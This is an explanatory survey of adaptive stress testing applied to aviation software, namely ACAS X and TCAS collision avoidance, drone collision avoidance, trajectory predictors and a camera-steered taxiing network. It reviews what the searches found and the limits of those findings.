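The researchers sorted the NMACs by hand, and several followed the same pattern. In the example that both papers describe, two aircraft are turning towards each other, with aircraft 1 slightly higher. ACAS X instructs aircraft 1 to climb, and instructs aircraft 2 first to stop climbing and then to descend. But the two aircraft cross in altitude before the pilot of aircraft 1 reacts, so aircraft 1 begins its climb from below aircraft 2. ACAS X reverses both instructions, but the pilots need another three seconds to react, and the NMAC occurs 36 seconds into the encounter.

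The delays leave little time for correction. An aircraft descending at 1,500 ft a minute, or 25 ft a second, drops 125 ft in a five-second delay, enough to go from 60 ft above another aircraft to 65 ft below it. If an aircraft climbing at 1,500 ft a minute has to reverse, it takes about six seconds after the three-second delay to reach the same rate of descent. This assumes an acceleration of a quarter of *g*, the value expected for ordinary ACAS X advisories.

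This failure also depended on the turns, which shortened the time before the aircraft met, and on two earlier changes in aircraft 1's vertical rate. The researchers found that most NMACs had several causes. In another altitude crossing, one aircraft was turning at 1.5 times the standard rate while the other descended quickly, a combination they considered very unlikely in operation.

Some failures are less informative about ACAS X. In one group, two aircraft flew level at different altitudes until one suddenly climbed or dived towards the other just before they passed, leaving too little time for any system to do much. The simulator also made such manoeuvres too likely, because it left out the traffic advisories that warn pilots about nearby aircraft well before an RA. ACAS X could issue RAs earlier to guard against sudden manoeuvres, but it would then interrupt many more flights that were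 in no danger.

In other encounters, a pilot maneuvered against the RA during the five-second delay and then complied. ACAS X prevented an NMAC in most of these cases, and the maneuver usually had to be very aggressive to cause one.

In the timed comparison described in the first section, the tree search found NMACs, while direct Monte Carlo sampling found none even after about 2,500 seconds of computing time. Guiding the search therefore helped, but direct sampling is the easiest method to beat. The papers mention faster ways to sample rare events, such as importance sampling, but the comparison did not include them.

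### A deadlock among three aircraft

With three aircraft, the search found NMACs from 25 of the 100 starting positions, using half as many runs per search. These encounters came from a different model, which aimed all three aircraft at the same point, so the higher number does not measure how much harder three aircraft are for ACAS X to handle.

The most informative failure involved coordination. ACAS X coordinates aircraft in pairs, using messages to settle which one will go up and which will go down. When three aircraft meet, A may have to pass above B, and B above C. B then receives conflicting messages. It stays level while A climbs and C descends, and all three are safe.

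The pairs can also form a loop, with A above B, B above C, and C above A. Every aircraft then receives conflicting messages. In the simulation, ACAS X gave all three a "multi-threat" advisory with the same vertical rate. The pilots complied, so the aircraft kept closing horizontally without gaining any vertical separation, and an NMAC occurred at 38 seconds.

Three pairs of aircraft with two choices each allow eight combinations, two of which are loops. If all the pairs decided at the same moment and each sent its higher aircraft up, no loop could occur. A loop can occur when the pairs decide at different moments or use something other than current altitude.

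The ACAS X developers already knew about the deadlock when the researchers reported it, and the ACAS X and TCAS teams were working on the problem. The result is still good evidence that the search can find a real design flaw without any hint of where to look. The solver had no information about coordination messages and used only the likelihoods, the distances and whether an NMAC had occurred.

Encounters involving three or more aircraft are rare. Londner and Moss report in *A Bayesian Network Model of Pilot Response to TCAS Resolution Advisories* (2017) that they made up about 0.3% of the encounters that a US radar network recorded after TCAS advisories. In *The assessment of pilot compliance with TCAS RAs* (2022), Michalski and Drozdowski of EUROCONTROL, the European air traffic organisation, found no advisory involving several threats in over nine million flight hours.

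In another three-aircraft failure, one aircraft was between a second below it and a third descending from above. ACAS X advised it to cross the path of one of the others instead of staying between them. The researchers called this a somewhat unfair test, because avoiding the near collision would probably have required action much earlier.

### Why 5.3 × 10<sup>−18</sup> is not a probability

The two-aircraft altitude crossing is the failure with the density of 5.3 × 10<sup>−18</sup> mentioned in the first section. This density is not a probability, and its size depends heavily on the units of measurement.

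If testers switch a model's vertical rate from feet per second to feet per minute, each density for vertical rate becomes 60 times smaller. Over the 36 seconds before the NMAC, this shrinks the likelihood of the same encounter by a factor of 60<sup>36</sup>, or about 10<sup>64</sup>.

The densities are useful for ranking paths that start from the same position and last equally long, but are less reliable for comparing different encounters. The three-aircraft deadlock has a density of 5.8 × 10<sup>−7</sup>, about 100 billion times that of the altitude crossing. But the search takes the starting positions as given, so this figure does not reflect how rarely three aircraft converge on one point.

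### What perfect pilots hide

Real pilots comply far less often than the simulated ones. Londner and Moss examined 80,955 US encounters from 2008 to 2016 in which the first TCAS advisory was to climb or descend. They counted a response if the aircraft reached 400 ft a minute in the right direction within 15 seconds, although the advised rate is 1,500. Pilots responded only 56% of the time. Excluding approaches to parallel runways, where many alerts are unnecessary and pilots can often see the other aircraft, the rate was 62%.

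Pilots were less willing to follow an advisory that opposed the aircraft's current vertical motion. The response rate for these advisories fell to 29%, or 47% excluding parallel approaches.

European radar data gave similar results, but the figures depend on how strictly compliance is judged. Michalski and Drozdowski studied 1,176 first advisories that lasted at least eight seconds. Under the strict method, which checks the vertical rate after eight seconds, pilots followed 38% of the advisories the researchers could assess and flew the opposite way in 34%. The international federations of air traffic controllers and pilots repeated these numbers in IFATCA's *TCAS Needs Your Help!* and called the trend alarming.

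The strict method is too harsh, however. Even a perfect pilot in level flight needs about 8.1 seconds (five to react and 3.1 to accelerate) to reach the required descent rate. Nine in ten of the "opposite" responses were to advisories to level off, and many of those aircraft had been climbing or descending too fast to do so within eight seconds. Allowing for reaction time and acceleration raised the share of advisories counted as followed to 55% and cut opposite responses to 1%. Pilots responded too weakly in 31% of cases and did not respond in 9%.

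AST could not find failures caused by a pilot ignoring an RA, because the solver did not control compliance. For example, it could not reproduce the Überlingen collision, in which one crew followed TCAS and the other did the opposite of what TCAS instructed. It also could not show whether ACAS X would detect that a pilot was not responding and change its instructions to the other aircraft.

Using an average compliance rate would not fully solve this. Londner and Moss simulated nearly four million TCAS encounters with different pilot models. In one model, every pilot had a 66% chance of following a climb or descend advisory. In another, the average was the same but the chance varied by encounter, and the estimated collision risk was higher. Pilots in the second model were less likely to respond when responding would have helped most. The response rates came mostly from harmless encounters,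 though, so pilots in real danger may behave differently.

There is still a good reason to make the simulated pilots comply. If 44% of pilots ignore an advisory and 56% follow it, ignoring it lowers the log-likelihood by only 0.24 compared with following it. A 17 ft disturbance lowers it by the same amount in the three-step example. A solver that could choose non-compliance would choose it almost every time, and most of the failures it returned would show only that an advisory does not help if nobody follows it. If the pilots always comply, the solver has to look for failures in the software's own decisions. A tester could run searches with and without forced compliance and report the results separately.

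The simulated pilots also took three seconds to follow a changed advisory, rather than the standard 2.5 seconds that Londner and Moss assumed. Two aircraft closing vertically at 50 ft per second cover 25 ft in that extra half-second, a quarter of the 100 ft limit for an NMAC. Since the most likely failures tend to only just cross the limit, the extra delay could determine whether some of them count as failures.

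The test used noise-free sensor measurements, so it could not find failures caused by measurement errors, such as an altimeter error. ACAS X chooses its advisories by weighing the positions the aircraft might be in, and the test did little to check how well it does this when measurements are uncertain. The software still had to estimate the other aircraft's motion from its distance, direction and altitude. All the aircraft also carried ACAS X, so the results do not cover encounters with an aircraft that has no collision avoidance system.

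### Grouping the failures automatically

Sorting failures by hand works for a few dozen encounters but not for hundreds. *Interpretable Categorization of Heterogeneous Time Series Data* (Lee, Kochenderfer and colleagues, 2017) used a decision tree to automate the sorting. A decision tree sorts cases through a series of yes-or-no questions, and the answers that lead to each group also describe it.

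The data came from stress tests of a later prototype, version 0.9.8, and contained 10,000 encounters, 863 of them NMACs. Each encounter had 77 variables recorded once a second for 50 seconds, or 3,850 values. An ordinary decision tree tests one value at a time, such as the vertical rate at second 21, so it may not detect the same event if it happens two seconds later in another encounter.

The new trees use tests that apply to the whole encounter, such as whether an advisory is ever active while the pilot is responding. A *grammar*, a set of rules for building valid expressions, defines the possible tests. These can check whether something is true at some point or throughout, compare values, and combine conditions with "and", "or" and "not".

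There are far too many possible questions to try them all, so the researchers used *genetic programming*. This starts with random questions, keeps the better ones, and creates new ones by swapping and changing their parts. The score to minimise was

$$f = w_1 I_G + w_2 N_e ,$$

where $I_G$ measures how mixed the two resulting groups are, $N_e$ measures the length of the question, and the weights $w_1$ and $w_2$ set the balance between them. A group that is half NMACs adds 0.5 to $I_G$, and a group of only one kind adds nothing. The length penalty keeps the questions short enough to read. After the best question has split the encounters in two, the algorithm repeats the process on each part, up to four levels deep.

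On encounters held back from training, the new trees were right 95.9% of the time and ordinary decision trees 93.8%. These figures make both methods look better than they are, because always answering "no NMAC" would be right 91.4% of the time. The paper's averages imply that the new trees recognised about 84% of the NMACs and ordinary trees about 65%. They also imply that more than a quarter of the encounters the new trees labelled as NMACs were not NMACs, so the groups contain some encounters that ended safely.

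One of the trees produced 16 groups, six of them for NMACs. One group matched the pattern the researchers had found by hand in 2015, in which the aircraft cross in altitude during the pilot's first delay. Another contained only two encounters, both with a sudden vertical manoeuvre just before the aircraft met. The size of a group does not show how common that failure is in real traffic, because the data came from a search for failures.

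A third group of failures showed a weakness that was not in the 2015 list. The aircraft crossed in altitude early and began to move apart, so ACAS X held back its advisory to avoid an unnecessary alert. The aircraft then turned back towards each other. Because they were still close in altitude, a fairly gentle manoeuvre was enough to cause an NMAC. One pilot began to follow the late advisory less than five seconds before the NMAC. Issuing advisories earlier might have prevented these failures, but it would also have alerted the many pilots who cross safely and keep moving apart.

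## Testing ACAS X against TCAS, the system it replaces

Before ACAS X could replace TCAS, its developers needed to know whether it would fail in encounters that TCAS handled safely. Stress testing ACAS X alone can't answer this, because TCAS would also fail in many of the encounters where ACAS X fails. Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues introduced *differential adaptive stress testing* in *Differential Adaptive Stress Testing of Airborne Collision Avoidance Systems* (2018). The method searches for the most likely path on which the system under test fails and an older system, the *baseline*, does not. It also suits *regression testing*, in which engineers check whether a new version of a program has broken something that worked in the previous one.

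### Searching two simulators at once

The method runs two copies of the simulator in parallel, one with ACAS X on both aircraft and one with TCAS. Both copies start from the same positions and receive the same random seed each second. The encounters are identical as long as the systems give the same advice. Once the advice differs, the aircraft fly differently. The same seed can then produce different pilot manoeuvres, because their probabilities depend on what the aircraft is already doing. Part of a difference in outcome can therefore be due to chance, such as a sharper turn in one run than in the other.

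The tree search needs no change, because it only passes in seeds and receives rewards. Two simulators driven by the same seed work like one larger simulator. Replaying a list of seeds returns both to the same earlier moment, and the reward function combines their results into one number. Running both simulators doubles the computing time.

A differential search can find failures that would be missed by the simpler method of running ordinary AST on ACAS X, replaying each failure with TCAS, and keeping those in which TCAS prevents the collision. The simpler method ignores TCAS during the search. Suppose the most likely near mid-air collision (NMAC) from some starting position is a sudden dive that defeats both systems, and a slower altitude crossing that defeats only ACAS X is a tenth as likely. Ordinary AST concentrates on the dive and returns it. The replay with TCAS also ends in an NMAC,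 so the tester discards the case and never finds the crossing. A differential search gets no reward for the dive, so it keeps searching for cases in which only ACAS X fails.

### A reward with five parts

The solver has to push one simulator towards failure and keep the other away from it, so the reward counts their results with opposite signs. Let $F_1$ be 1 if the run with the new system ends in an NMAC and 0 if it does not. Let $d_1$ be the miss distance in that run and $p_{1,t}$ the likelihood of its disturbances at step $t$. With $F_2$, $d_2$ and $p_{2,t}$ for the baseline, the total reward is

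$$R_E F_1 - d_1(1-F_1) - R_E F_2 + d_2(1-F_2) + \sum_t \left(\log p_{1,t} + \log p_{2,t}\right).$$

The first two terms are the event reward and miss penalty from ordinary AST. The next two are the same terms for the baseline with their signs reversed, and the fifth adds the log-likelihoods of both runs. The table shows the sum of the first four terms for an event reward of 10,000 and made-up miss distances in feet.

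| ACAS X | TCAS | Reward before likelihood |
|---|---|---|
| NMAC | misses by 600 ft | 10,600 |
| misses by 400 ft | misses by 600 ft | 200 |
| NMAC | NMAC | 0 |
| misses by 400 ft | NMAC | −10,400 |

This reward does not quite match the stated goal of finding the most likely path. In ordinary AST, all failures receive the same event reward, so their ranking depends only on likelihood. Here, the reward for a failure also increases with the distance between the TCAS aircraft as they pass. With distances in feet, an extra 10 ft outweighs a roughly 22,000-fold drop in the combined likelihood of the two runs. The search may therefore select an unlikely encounter that TCAS resolves by a wide margin over a likelier one that it resolves narrowly. Capping the TCAS miss distance used in the reward would limit this effect.

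The 2018 experiment also applied a large penalty to runs in which a pilot accelerated hard against an advisory, because the ACAS X team already knew about such failures and wanted to see others.

### What the two searches found

The researchers searched 2,700 two-aircraft encounters drawn from Lincoln Laboratory's encounter model. They compared ACAS Xa version 0.10.3 with TCAS II version 7.1, the current standard. Each search used 3,000 runs and took three hours on one processor, for a total of 8,100 processor-hours. The program kept the ten highest-reward paths from each search, 27,000 in all.

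In 28 of those paths, ACAS X had an NMAC and TCAS did not. These paths came from only 10 of the 2,700 starting positions, whereas the earlier search of ACAS X alone had found NMACs from 18 of 100. The two rates are not directly comparable, because the searches tested different prototypes. Still, a much lower rate would be expected here, since it is harder to find paths where only ACAS X has an NMAC. The researchers judged all 28 to be operationally rare.

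In their journal article, Lee and colleagues then reversed the roles and searched for encounters in which only TCAS failed. They found 39 paths from 22 starting positions and reported this as 39.3% more NMACs for TCAS.

That percentage compares paths, which are not independent. Ten paths from one search share a starting position and can share most of their seeds, so several may be small variations on the same failure. The ACAS X failures averaged 2.8 paths per starting position and the TCAS failures 1.8, so counting paths makes the gap between the systems look smaller than it is. Counting each starting position once gives 22 for TCAS and 10 for ACAS X.

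Even this comparison rests on small numbers. If the two kinds of failure were equally easy to find, chance would produce a split at least as uneven as 22 to 10 about one time in 20. Random simulation provides much stronger evidence about overall safety. In sets of up to 75 million encounters, this version of ACAS X had 17% to 54% fewer NMACs than TCAS. The differential search is more useful for showing what happens in the encounters where ACAS X does worse.

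Like the earlier tests, the comparison used noise-free sensors and pilots who always complied. Sybert Stroeve of the Royal Netherlands Aerospace Centre argues that sensor errors and variation among pilots have generally received too little attention in the validation of collision avoidance systems. Adding sensor noise could change which system fails more often, because TCAS, unlike ACAS X, uses a single estimate of an intruder's position.

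### A fast climb and a late advisory

In one ACAS X failure, an aircraft flies roughly straight and level while the other turns and climbs at more than 80 ft a second. ACAS X tells the climbing aircraft to level off, but too late, and an NMAC occurs 45 seconds into the encounter. TCAS resolves the same conflict by issuing resolution advisories (RAs) to both aircraft earlier.

At 80 ft a second, the aircraft climbs 400 ft during the pilot's five-second delay. Levelling off at the expected quarter of *g* takes another 10 seconds and almost 400 ft. To level off 100 ft below the other aircraft, it therefore needs an RA while it is still about 900 ft below. Each second of waiting uses up 80 ft of that distance. The turn made the timing harder because it brought the aircraft together sooner.

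Another failure looks similar but has a different cause. Two aircraft, one climbing and one descending, approach each other's altitude at more than 70 ft a second each. ACAS X tells both to level off, but they have less than the roughly 1,300 ft between them that they need to stop before crossing, given the delay and the time needed to slow down. After they cross, ACAS X strengthens its advice in the original directions, which now send the aircraft back towards each other.

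TCAS issued no RA in this encounter, and the aircraft passed safely. The TCAS run therefore shows roughly what would have happened with no avoidance system, so ACAS X probably caused this NMAC. Lee and colleagues present the case as an example of how late alerts can do harm at high vertical rates. An earlier RA might have helped, but TCAS did better without issuing one. The first encounter is a clearer example of a late alert.

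### Three altitude crossings with TCAS

In one of the TCAS failures, two aircraft approach almost head-on at nearly the same altitude. TCAS issues its first RAs just as they cross in altitude. By the time the pilots respond, the advice no longer fits the aircraft's relative positions, and following it brings them closer vertically. TCAS then reverses both RAs, but the aircraft cross a second time before the pilots react, so the reversed advice is also wrong. The pilots follow it, and the aircraft cross a third time and have an NMAC at 40 seconds.

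ACAS X handled the same encounter by issuing its RAs slightly earlier, telling the aircraft to cross, and not changing that advice. Better tracking may have helped, since one aircraft changed its vertical rate just before the first RAs. Both systems estimate an intruder's vertical rate from its reported altitudes, which come in steps of 25 ft. An aircraft descending at 5 ft a second therefore reports a new altitude only once every five seconds. TCAS smooths these reports with a simple filter, while ACAS X uses a modified Kalman filter, which follows changes with less error and delay.

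TCAS reversed its advice in three of the four failures that the article describes. As in the earlier tests of ACAS X, the aircraft crossed in altitude while a pilot was still reacting.

### Fewer alerts or earlier ones

TCAS alerted earlier in two of the three published ACAS X failures, while ACAS X gave earlier advice in at least three of the four published TCAS failures. These examples don't show which system usually alerts first, because each search selects encounters that the tested system handled badly.

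Across recorded US encounters, ACAS X issued 52% fewer alerts than TCAS. Lee and colleagues attribute part of this reduction to ACAS X's tendency to wait before alerting, which also leaves less time to respond when an aircraft is climbing or descending fast. Earlier alerts might be worth the extra interruptions, depending on how often each kind of encounter occurs, but the stress-testing search does not measure that.

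### What the tests contributed to approval

According to the journal article, the results contributed to the certification case for ACAS X, which led RTCA to accept the system in September 2018. RTCA's acceptance covered only the design, and each manufacturer's unit still needed FAA approval. The FAA's TCAS Program Office helped fund the tests, and in 2018 Lee and colleagues described differential stress testing as one of the tools the agency was using to validate ACAS X.

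Stress testing is less prominent in RTCA's own records from that year. When RTCA's *Special Committee 147* (2018) agreed to start the final review of the standard, the supporting material included a table of performance measures and a safety report from the FAA's programme office. The minutes do not mention stress testing, although the safety report may have drawn on it. They do link design changes to flights in ordinary traffic, where crews recorded 1,333 encounters in 642 flight hours. These encounters revealed six possible problems in the logic, and the developers resolved all six in Run 15. Version 0.10.3 also belonged to Run 15, so the differential search tested software close to what the committee reviewed.

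Neither these minutes nor the AST papers link a particular change in ACAS X to a failure that AST found. The papers describe two problems that the developers already knew about: the three-aircraft deadlock and pilots manoeuvring against an advisory. Katz and colleagues report that the developers spent 15 months repeatedly testing and adjusting ACAS X, and a stress test could have influenced that work without any public record of it. The differential results may have mainly provided reassurance, since a search for encounters in which ACAS X did worse than TCAS found only unusual ones.

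Stress testing had a documented role by March 2023, when RTCA's *Special Committee 147* (2023) voted on a revised ACAS Xa standard. Samantha Smearcheck of the Johns Hopkins University Applied Physics Laboratory presented regression tests comparing the revised software with the previous version and TCAS II. It is unclear from the minutes whether the tests used an adaptive search.

Smearcheck reported no major safety concerns, but NMACs had increased slightly in a few kinds of encounter. In some, the first RA was weak and a stronger or reversed one came too late. In others, the aircraft with priority in coordination did not respond to its advisory, and new advice to the other aircraft failed to prevent the NMAC. The AST experiments could not have found the second weakness because their pilots always complied. Smearcheck recommended further work on the next set of changes, and warned that some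 scenarios were unrealistic and that the results did not represent real-world probabilities. The committee approved the revision at the same meeting.

The *European ACAS Xa CP1 validation report*, a separate assessment written for the European Union Aviation Safety Agency, used random simulation to compare an updated ACAS Xa with TCAS in close encounters representing about thirty billion flight hours.

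### Stress tests for small drones

The FAA also developed ACAS sXu, a version for small drones that fly beyond their operator's sight. Lipkis, Lee and colleagues tested a prototype in *Adaptive Stress Testing of Collision Avoidance Systems for Small UASs* (2022; UAS means unmanned aircraft system). They counted a failure when two aircraft came within 50 ft horizontally and 15 ft vertically of each other. AST suits independent testing, which aims to find unexpected problems, because it doesn't need an expert to specify where to search.

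The team replaced the tree search with *proximal policy optimization*, a deep reinforcement learning algorithm. It trains a neural network to choose disturbances and improves the network's choices in small steps. It performed significantly better than the tree search.

*Discovery and Analysis of Rare High-Impact Failure Modes Using Adversarial RL-Informed Sampling* (Lipkis and Agogino, 2023) describes tests in which the solver controlled the drones' turns, vertical rates and forward acceleration. Because the network chose these values directly, it could make a promising turn slightly sharper or gentler, which a search over seeds cannot do. Even though the drones followed advisories after a one-second delay, the trained network caused failures at a rate of 97%. As in the earlier searches, this rate reflects a deliberate attempt to cause failures and does not estimate how often they would occur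 in normal use. The work aimed to give the system's developers stress-testing tools while they were still working on it.

Lipkis and Agogino also used a trained network to estimate the probability of failure. Their method mixes ordinary disturbances with disturbances shifted towards the network's choices, so that failures occur often. It gives each failure a weight equal to its likelihood under the original disturbance model divided by its likelihood under the shifted one. The average weight over all runs, counting runs that don't fail as zero, is the estimated probability of failure.

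They tried this on a simple runway problem with a known failure probability of 4.0 × 10<sup>−13</sup>. Direct sampling would need about 2.5 trillion runs on average to find one failure. They trained on 25,000 samples, then used 10 million runs to estimate the probability at 3.3 × 10<sup>−13</sup>, with a standard error of 1.4 × 10<sup>−13</sup>. They did not report a failure probability for ACAS sXu.

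## Other aircraft software: flight-path prediction and camera-based taxiing

Collision avoidance software reacts to events second by second, which suits a search that picks one disturbance at a time. Two studies from 2020 applied AST to aircraft software that fits this pattern less well. One tested a program that computes a whole route at once, and the other tested a neural network that steers using camera images, which have too many pixels for a solver to set individually.

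### What a trajectory predictor computes

An airliner's flight management system handles navigation and much of the flight planning. Its *trajectory predictor* turns a flight plan into an exact path. The plan gives the airports, the waypoints between them, the aircraft's weight and the expected winds. The path is a chain of straight lines and circular arcs. The guidance software uses this path to command the autopilot.

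Moss, Lee and colleagues (2020), in *Adaptive Stress Testing of Trajectory Predictions in Flight Management Systems*, worked with GE Aviation to test the trajectory predictor of a commercial system still in development. They searched for turns where the predictor's reported arc length differed by more than 10 ft from the length calculated by multiplying the radius by the angle turned, in radians. For example, a 60-degree turn with a radius of 5 nautical miles is 5.236 nautical miles long, so a reported length of 5.3 nautical miles would be wrong by about 390 ft and count as a failure.

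This check compares the predictor's output with itself, so it does not need a second program to supply the correct path. The team also tried defining failure as gaps between segments, kinks where a line meets a turn, and sudden changes of direction. *Algorithms for Efficient Validation of Black-Box Systems* (Moss, 2021) reports that these definitions proved inadequate.

### Scoring a run only when it ends

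The predictor needs the complete flight plan before it produces a path, so there is no path to evaluate while the solver is still choosing waypoints. Running the predictor on every partial plan would have been too slow.

The solver builds a plan one waypoint at a time. Each seed determines the wind and the direction and distance from the previous waypoint. The simulator stores these choices and their likelihoods. After 12 waypoints, it runs the predictor once, and the tree search uses the resulting score to update every branch it took. A search of 5,000 runs therefore needs 5,000 predictions instead of up to 60,000. The solver also inserts the best seed found so far halfway through the random part of each run, which steers new plans towards known failures.

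The team changed the reward as well. The standard version gives every failure the same event reward, but this one also counts severity:

$$R=\begin{cases}100\,(\log p-d) & \text{if the run ends in a failure}\\ \log p-d & \text{if it ends without one,}\end{cases}\qquad d=100\,\ln\frac{10}{e}.$$

Here $p$ is the likelihood of the plan and $e$ is its largest arc-length error in feet. The miss distance $d$ is 230 at an error of 1 ft, 0 at 10 ft and −230 at 100 ft, so the reward keeps increasing with the error after the run has failed.

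An error ten times as large raises this reward as much as a 10<sup>100</sup>-fold increase in likelihood, so the search prioritizes the severity of failures over their likelihood.

The factor of 100 is also counterproductive for mild failures. Suppose the log-likelihood is −250, which is within the range the study plots for failures. A plan with a 50 ft error then scores about −8,900, while a plan with a harmless 1 ft error scores −480. At that likelihood, the solver gets a higher score for finding no failure than for finding one with an error below roughly 120 ft.

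### The cross-entropy method

Moss and colleagues compared AST with direct Monte Carlo sampling and the *cross-entropy method*. The cross-entropy method draws a batch of random inputs, scores them and keeps the best, called the *elite samples*. It then fits a new distribution to these samples and draws the next batch from it.

In the three-step example from the first section, two aircraft start 300 ft apart in altitude, and a run fails if they close more than 200 ft. A tester runs 1,000 random encounters and keeps the 100 in which the aircraft close the most distance. In these, the aircraft close about 25 ft per step on average, instead of zero. The tester draws the next 1,000 runs from normal distributions with that mean and a slightly smaller spread. After two more rounds of selection, the mean rises to 47 ft and then 65 ft. About 430 of the 1,000 runs in the fourth batch end in failure.

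To estimate how often failures would occur naturally, the tester reweights them as Lipkis and Agogino did for their runway problem.

The method can get stuck if the distribution narrows too quickly. In the example, the 100 best runs all close about the same total distance. If the new distribution also reproduces the correlations between steps, later batches become nearly identical and the search stalls after closing about 130 ft. Moss notes that the method needs enough samples and a wide enough starting distribution to avoid this.

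### What 5,000 runs found

Each method had 5,000 runs on flight plans from San Francisco to Los Angeles. The team also sampled 5,000 routes from the navigation database that the developers already searched for failures. The last column of the table gives the study's miss distances converted back into lengths.

| Method | Failures | First failure | Largest arc-length error |
|---|---|---|---|
| AST | 4,394 | run 61 | 159 nautical miles |
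| Cross-entropy method | 24 | run 249 | 79 nautical miles |
| Direct Monte Carlo | 5 | run 128 | 130 nautical miles |
| Database routes | 0 | none | 2 inches |

Many of the 4,394 failures are slight variations of others, because after about 500 runs the solver mostly repeated failures it had already found. Lipkis and Agogino describe this as a general limitation of AST, saying that with enough training, its best results all become minor variations of one failure.

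The predictor failed on about 1 in 1,000 random plans, so direct sampling was enough to show that it had a problem. AST was more useful for producing many examples of failures, including some of a kind the other methods missed.

The AST failures were on average about 13 times as likely as the five found by direct sampling. The study defines this figure as a ratio of log-likelihoods, but the published values make sense only as a ratio of likelihoods. The gain is small, given that a plan with all 48 of its random numbers at their average values is more than 10<sup>10</sup> times as likely as a typical random plan. Much more likely failures may therefore exist, and a reward that puts severity first does little to steer the solver toward them.

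The cross-entropy method did poorly, even though the testers gave it an advantage by starting it with flight plans whose waypoints averaged 1 nautical mile apart, compared with 50 in the random plans. It converged on a region with few failures, and those were far less likely than the ones direct sampling found.

### What the engineers learned

Many failures came from plans with two identical waypoints in a row. Some failures that only AST found involved waypoints that were close together but not identical. In one, two waypoints were 486 ft apart, and the predicted turn continued about 3 nautical miles past its intended end.

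Moss adds that duplicate waypoints do not always cause a failure, because the surrounding waypoints also matter. An engineer who tried one duplicate in an otherwise ordinary plan could miss the problem. Certification under the DO-178C software standard relies on *requirements-based testing*, which checks the program against each written requirement. The researchers wanted to find faults that such tests would miss, but they did not run those tests for comparison. As evidence, they report that the developers' usual database routes produced no failures in the sample.

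The database result also raises doubts about how much the failures matter in service. An expert chose the mean and spread of the distances between random waypoints, and those settings put two waypoints within 500 ft in a few plans per thousand. Real routes may almost never have waypoints that close together. The guidance software might also correct a bad arc before the autopilot follows it, but the engineers could check this only by running the whole flight management system.

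The researchers gave the engineers input files that replay the failures exactly. According to Moss, the developers were using the method during development in 2021 to supplement the tests required for certification.

### Steering a taxiing aircraft by camera

Julian, Lee and Kochenderfer (2020) tested a neural network used to steer a simulated Cessna Caravan along a runway at 5 metres a second in *Validation of Image-Based Neural Network Controllers through Adaptive Stress Testing*. A camera on the right wing takes one picture a second, and a program shrinks each picture to 8 by 16 grey pixels with brightness from 0 to 1. The network estimates the aircraft's heading and its distance from the centreline, and a simple formula converts these into a rudder command.

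The controller did well in 400 ordinary simulations with varied clouds and starting positions. After 20 seconds, the aircraft was 0.29 m from the centreline on average and never much more than 1 m away. In the stress test, failure meant straying more than 10 m from the centreline within the first 200 m of runway.

The disturbances were small changes to the pixels. Even with two options per pixel, a 128-pixel image has more than 10<sup>38</sup> possible versions, and the solver would have to pick one every second. The researchers instead had the solver choose only how much any pixel could change and whether to push the rudder command up or down. A program called Marabou then found the image change within that limit that moved the command furthest in that direction.

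Marabou is a tool for verifying properties of neural networks. The researchers used it to check whether changing each pixel by at most a given amount could move the rudder command by at least a given amount. Marabou either finds an altered image that does this or proves that none exists. The researchers ran ten of these checks at a time to narrow down the largest possible change in the rudder command. Marabou requires access to the network's weights, so only the flight simulator remained a black box.

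For comparison, the researchers replaced Marabou with the best of 5,000 random image changes at each step. With pixel changes of up to 0.035, the aircraft never strayed more than 5 m. Random changes mostly cancel out. If every pixel mattered equally, the best of 5,000 would have only about a fifth to a third of the maximum effect. The researchers did not try faster attacks that use the network's gradients, so the comparison does not show that a verification tool was necessary.

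### How the aircraft left the runway

The researchers used both the tree search from the ACAS X tests and *deep Q-learning*, which trains a neural network to predict the total future reward of each action. The table shows some of their results.

| Solver | Choices per step | Largest pixel change | Steps to failure | Log-likelihood |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tree search | 2 | 0.027 | no failure found | none |
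| Tree search | 2 | 0.028 | 26 | −125.8 |
| Tree search | 2 | 0.035 | 21 | −147.9 |
| Tree search | 2 | 0.040 | 11 | −98.1 |
| Tree search | 6 | 0.035 | 46 | −249.5 |
| Deep Q-learning | 2 | 0.035 | 28 | −197.2 |
| Deep Q-learning | 6 | 0.035 | 27 | −166.7 |

With a limit of 0.040, pushing the aircraft left at every step was enough. At 0.035 that no longer worked, so the solver turned the aircraft right before swinging it sharply left. With six choices, the aircraft weaved across the centreline in growing swings until it left the runway.

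Giving the tree search six choices instead of two made its result worse. The six included the original two, so it could still have found the 21-step failure, but it returned a much less likely one. Deep Q-learning handled six choices better and learned a policy that works from many starting positions, but it took 24 to 36 hours, while the tree search took one to six.

In the failures, the altered images darkened the lines along the runway's edges, and the aircraft crossed the centreline in a gap between its painted dashes, where the network was easier to mislead. To check this, the researchers replayed the same disturbances from different points along the runway. The aircraft reached the edge when it crossed the centreline between dashes, but otherwise stayed on the runway.

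### Whether a real camera could produce these images

Each pixel change is small, at most 0.028, or about 7 levels on the usual brightness scale of 0 to 255. But ordinary camera noise would almost never produce the changes needed, because they have to form a pattern across the whole image that is tailored to this particular network, and a new pattern has to appear every second.

The study's likelihoods do not reflect how improbable such patterns are, because they depend only on the largest pixel change. Altering all 128 pixels by 0.028 counts as no less likely than altering one by that amount. The researchers also assumed that the size of the change follows a normal distribution, instead of measuring it on a camera. The published numbers imply a standard deviation of 0.01, which gives a change of at least 0.028 a chance of about 0.5% in any one image. The chance of 26 such images in a row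 is about 10<sup>−60</sup> if the images are independent.

But real disturbances often persist. Dirt on the lens affects every image until someone cleans it off, so 26 affected images in a row may be almost as likely as one. Real disturbances can also be much larger than 0.04. A puddle's reflection or a skid mark, for example, may change some pixels completely. So if the solver finds no failure at 0.027, that doesn't show that the controller is safe.

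As in the ACAS X tests, the choice of units affects how failures of different lengths rank. The 11-step failure is still more likely than the 26-step one when each is compared with undisturbed runs of the same length (−88 versus −102).

The search found a weakness that is more plausible than the images that revealed it, because real runways have worn edge markings and gaps between dashes. Engineers could test both directly. Julian and colleagues left skid marks, puddles and trials with a real aircraft to future work.

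*Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers Using Generative Models* (2021) tested a taxiing controller differently, using runway images from a generative model. In simulations from nine starting positions, the aircraft stayed on the runway and moved towards the centre with both original and generated images. Simulations cannot cover every possible path, so the paper then used formal verification.

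### NASA's software and other uses

NASA's Ames Research Center has released its stress-testing tools as an open-source package called AdaStress. A tester can connect a simulator in two ways. With a black-box connection, the solver sets only the random seeds, as in the ACAS X tests. With a gray-box connection, it can read the random variables and set their values directly. The type of connection determines which solvers the tester can use.

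NASA lists AdaStress in its Software Engineering Handbook, with Ames as the only named user. The entry also covers the grammar-based decision trees that sort failures into groups.

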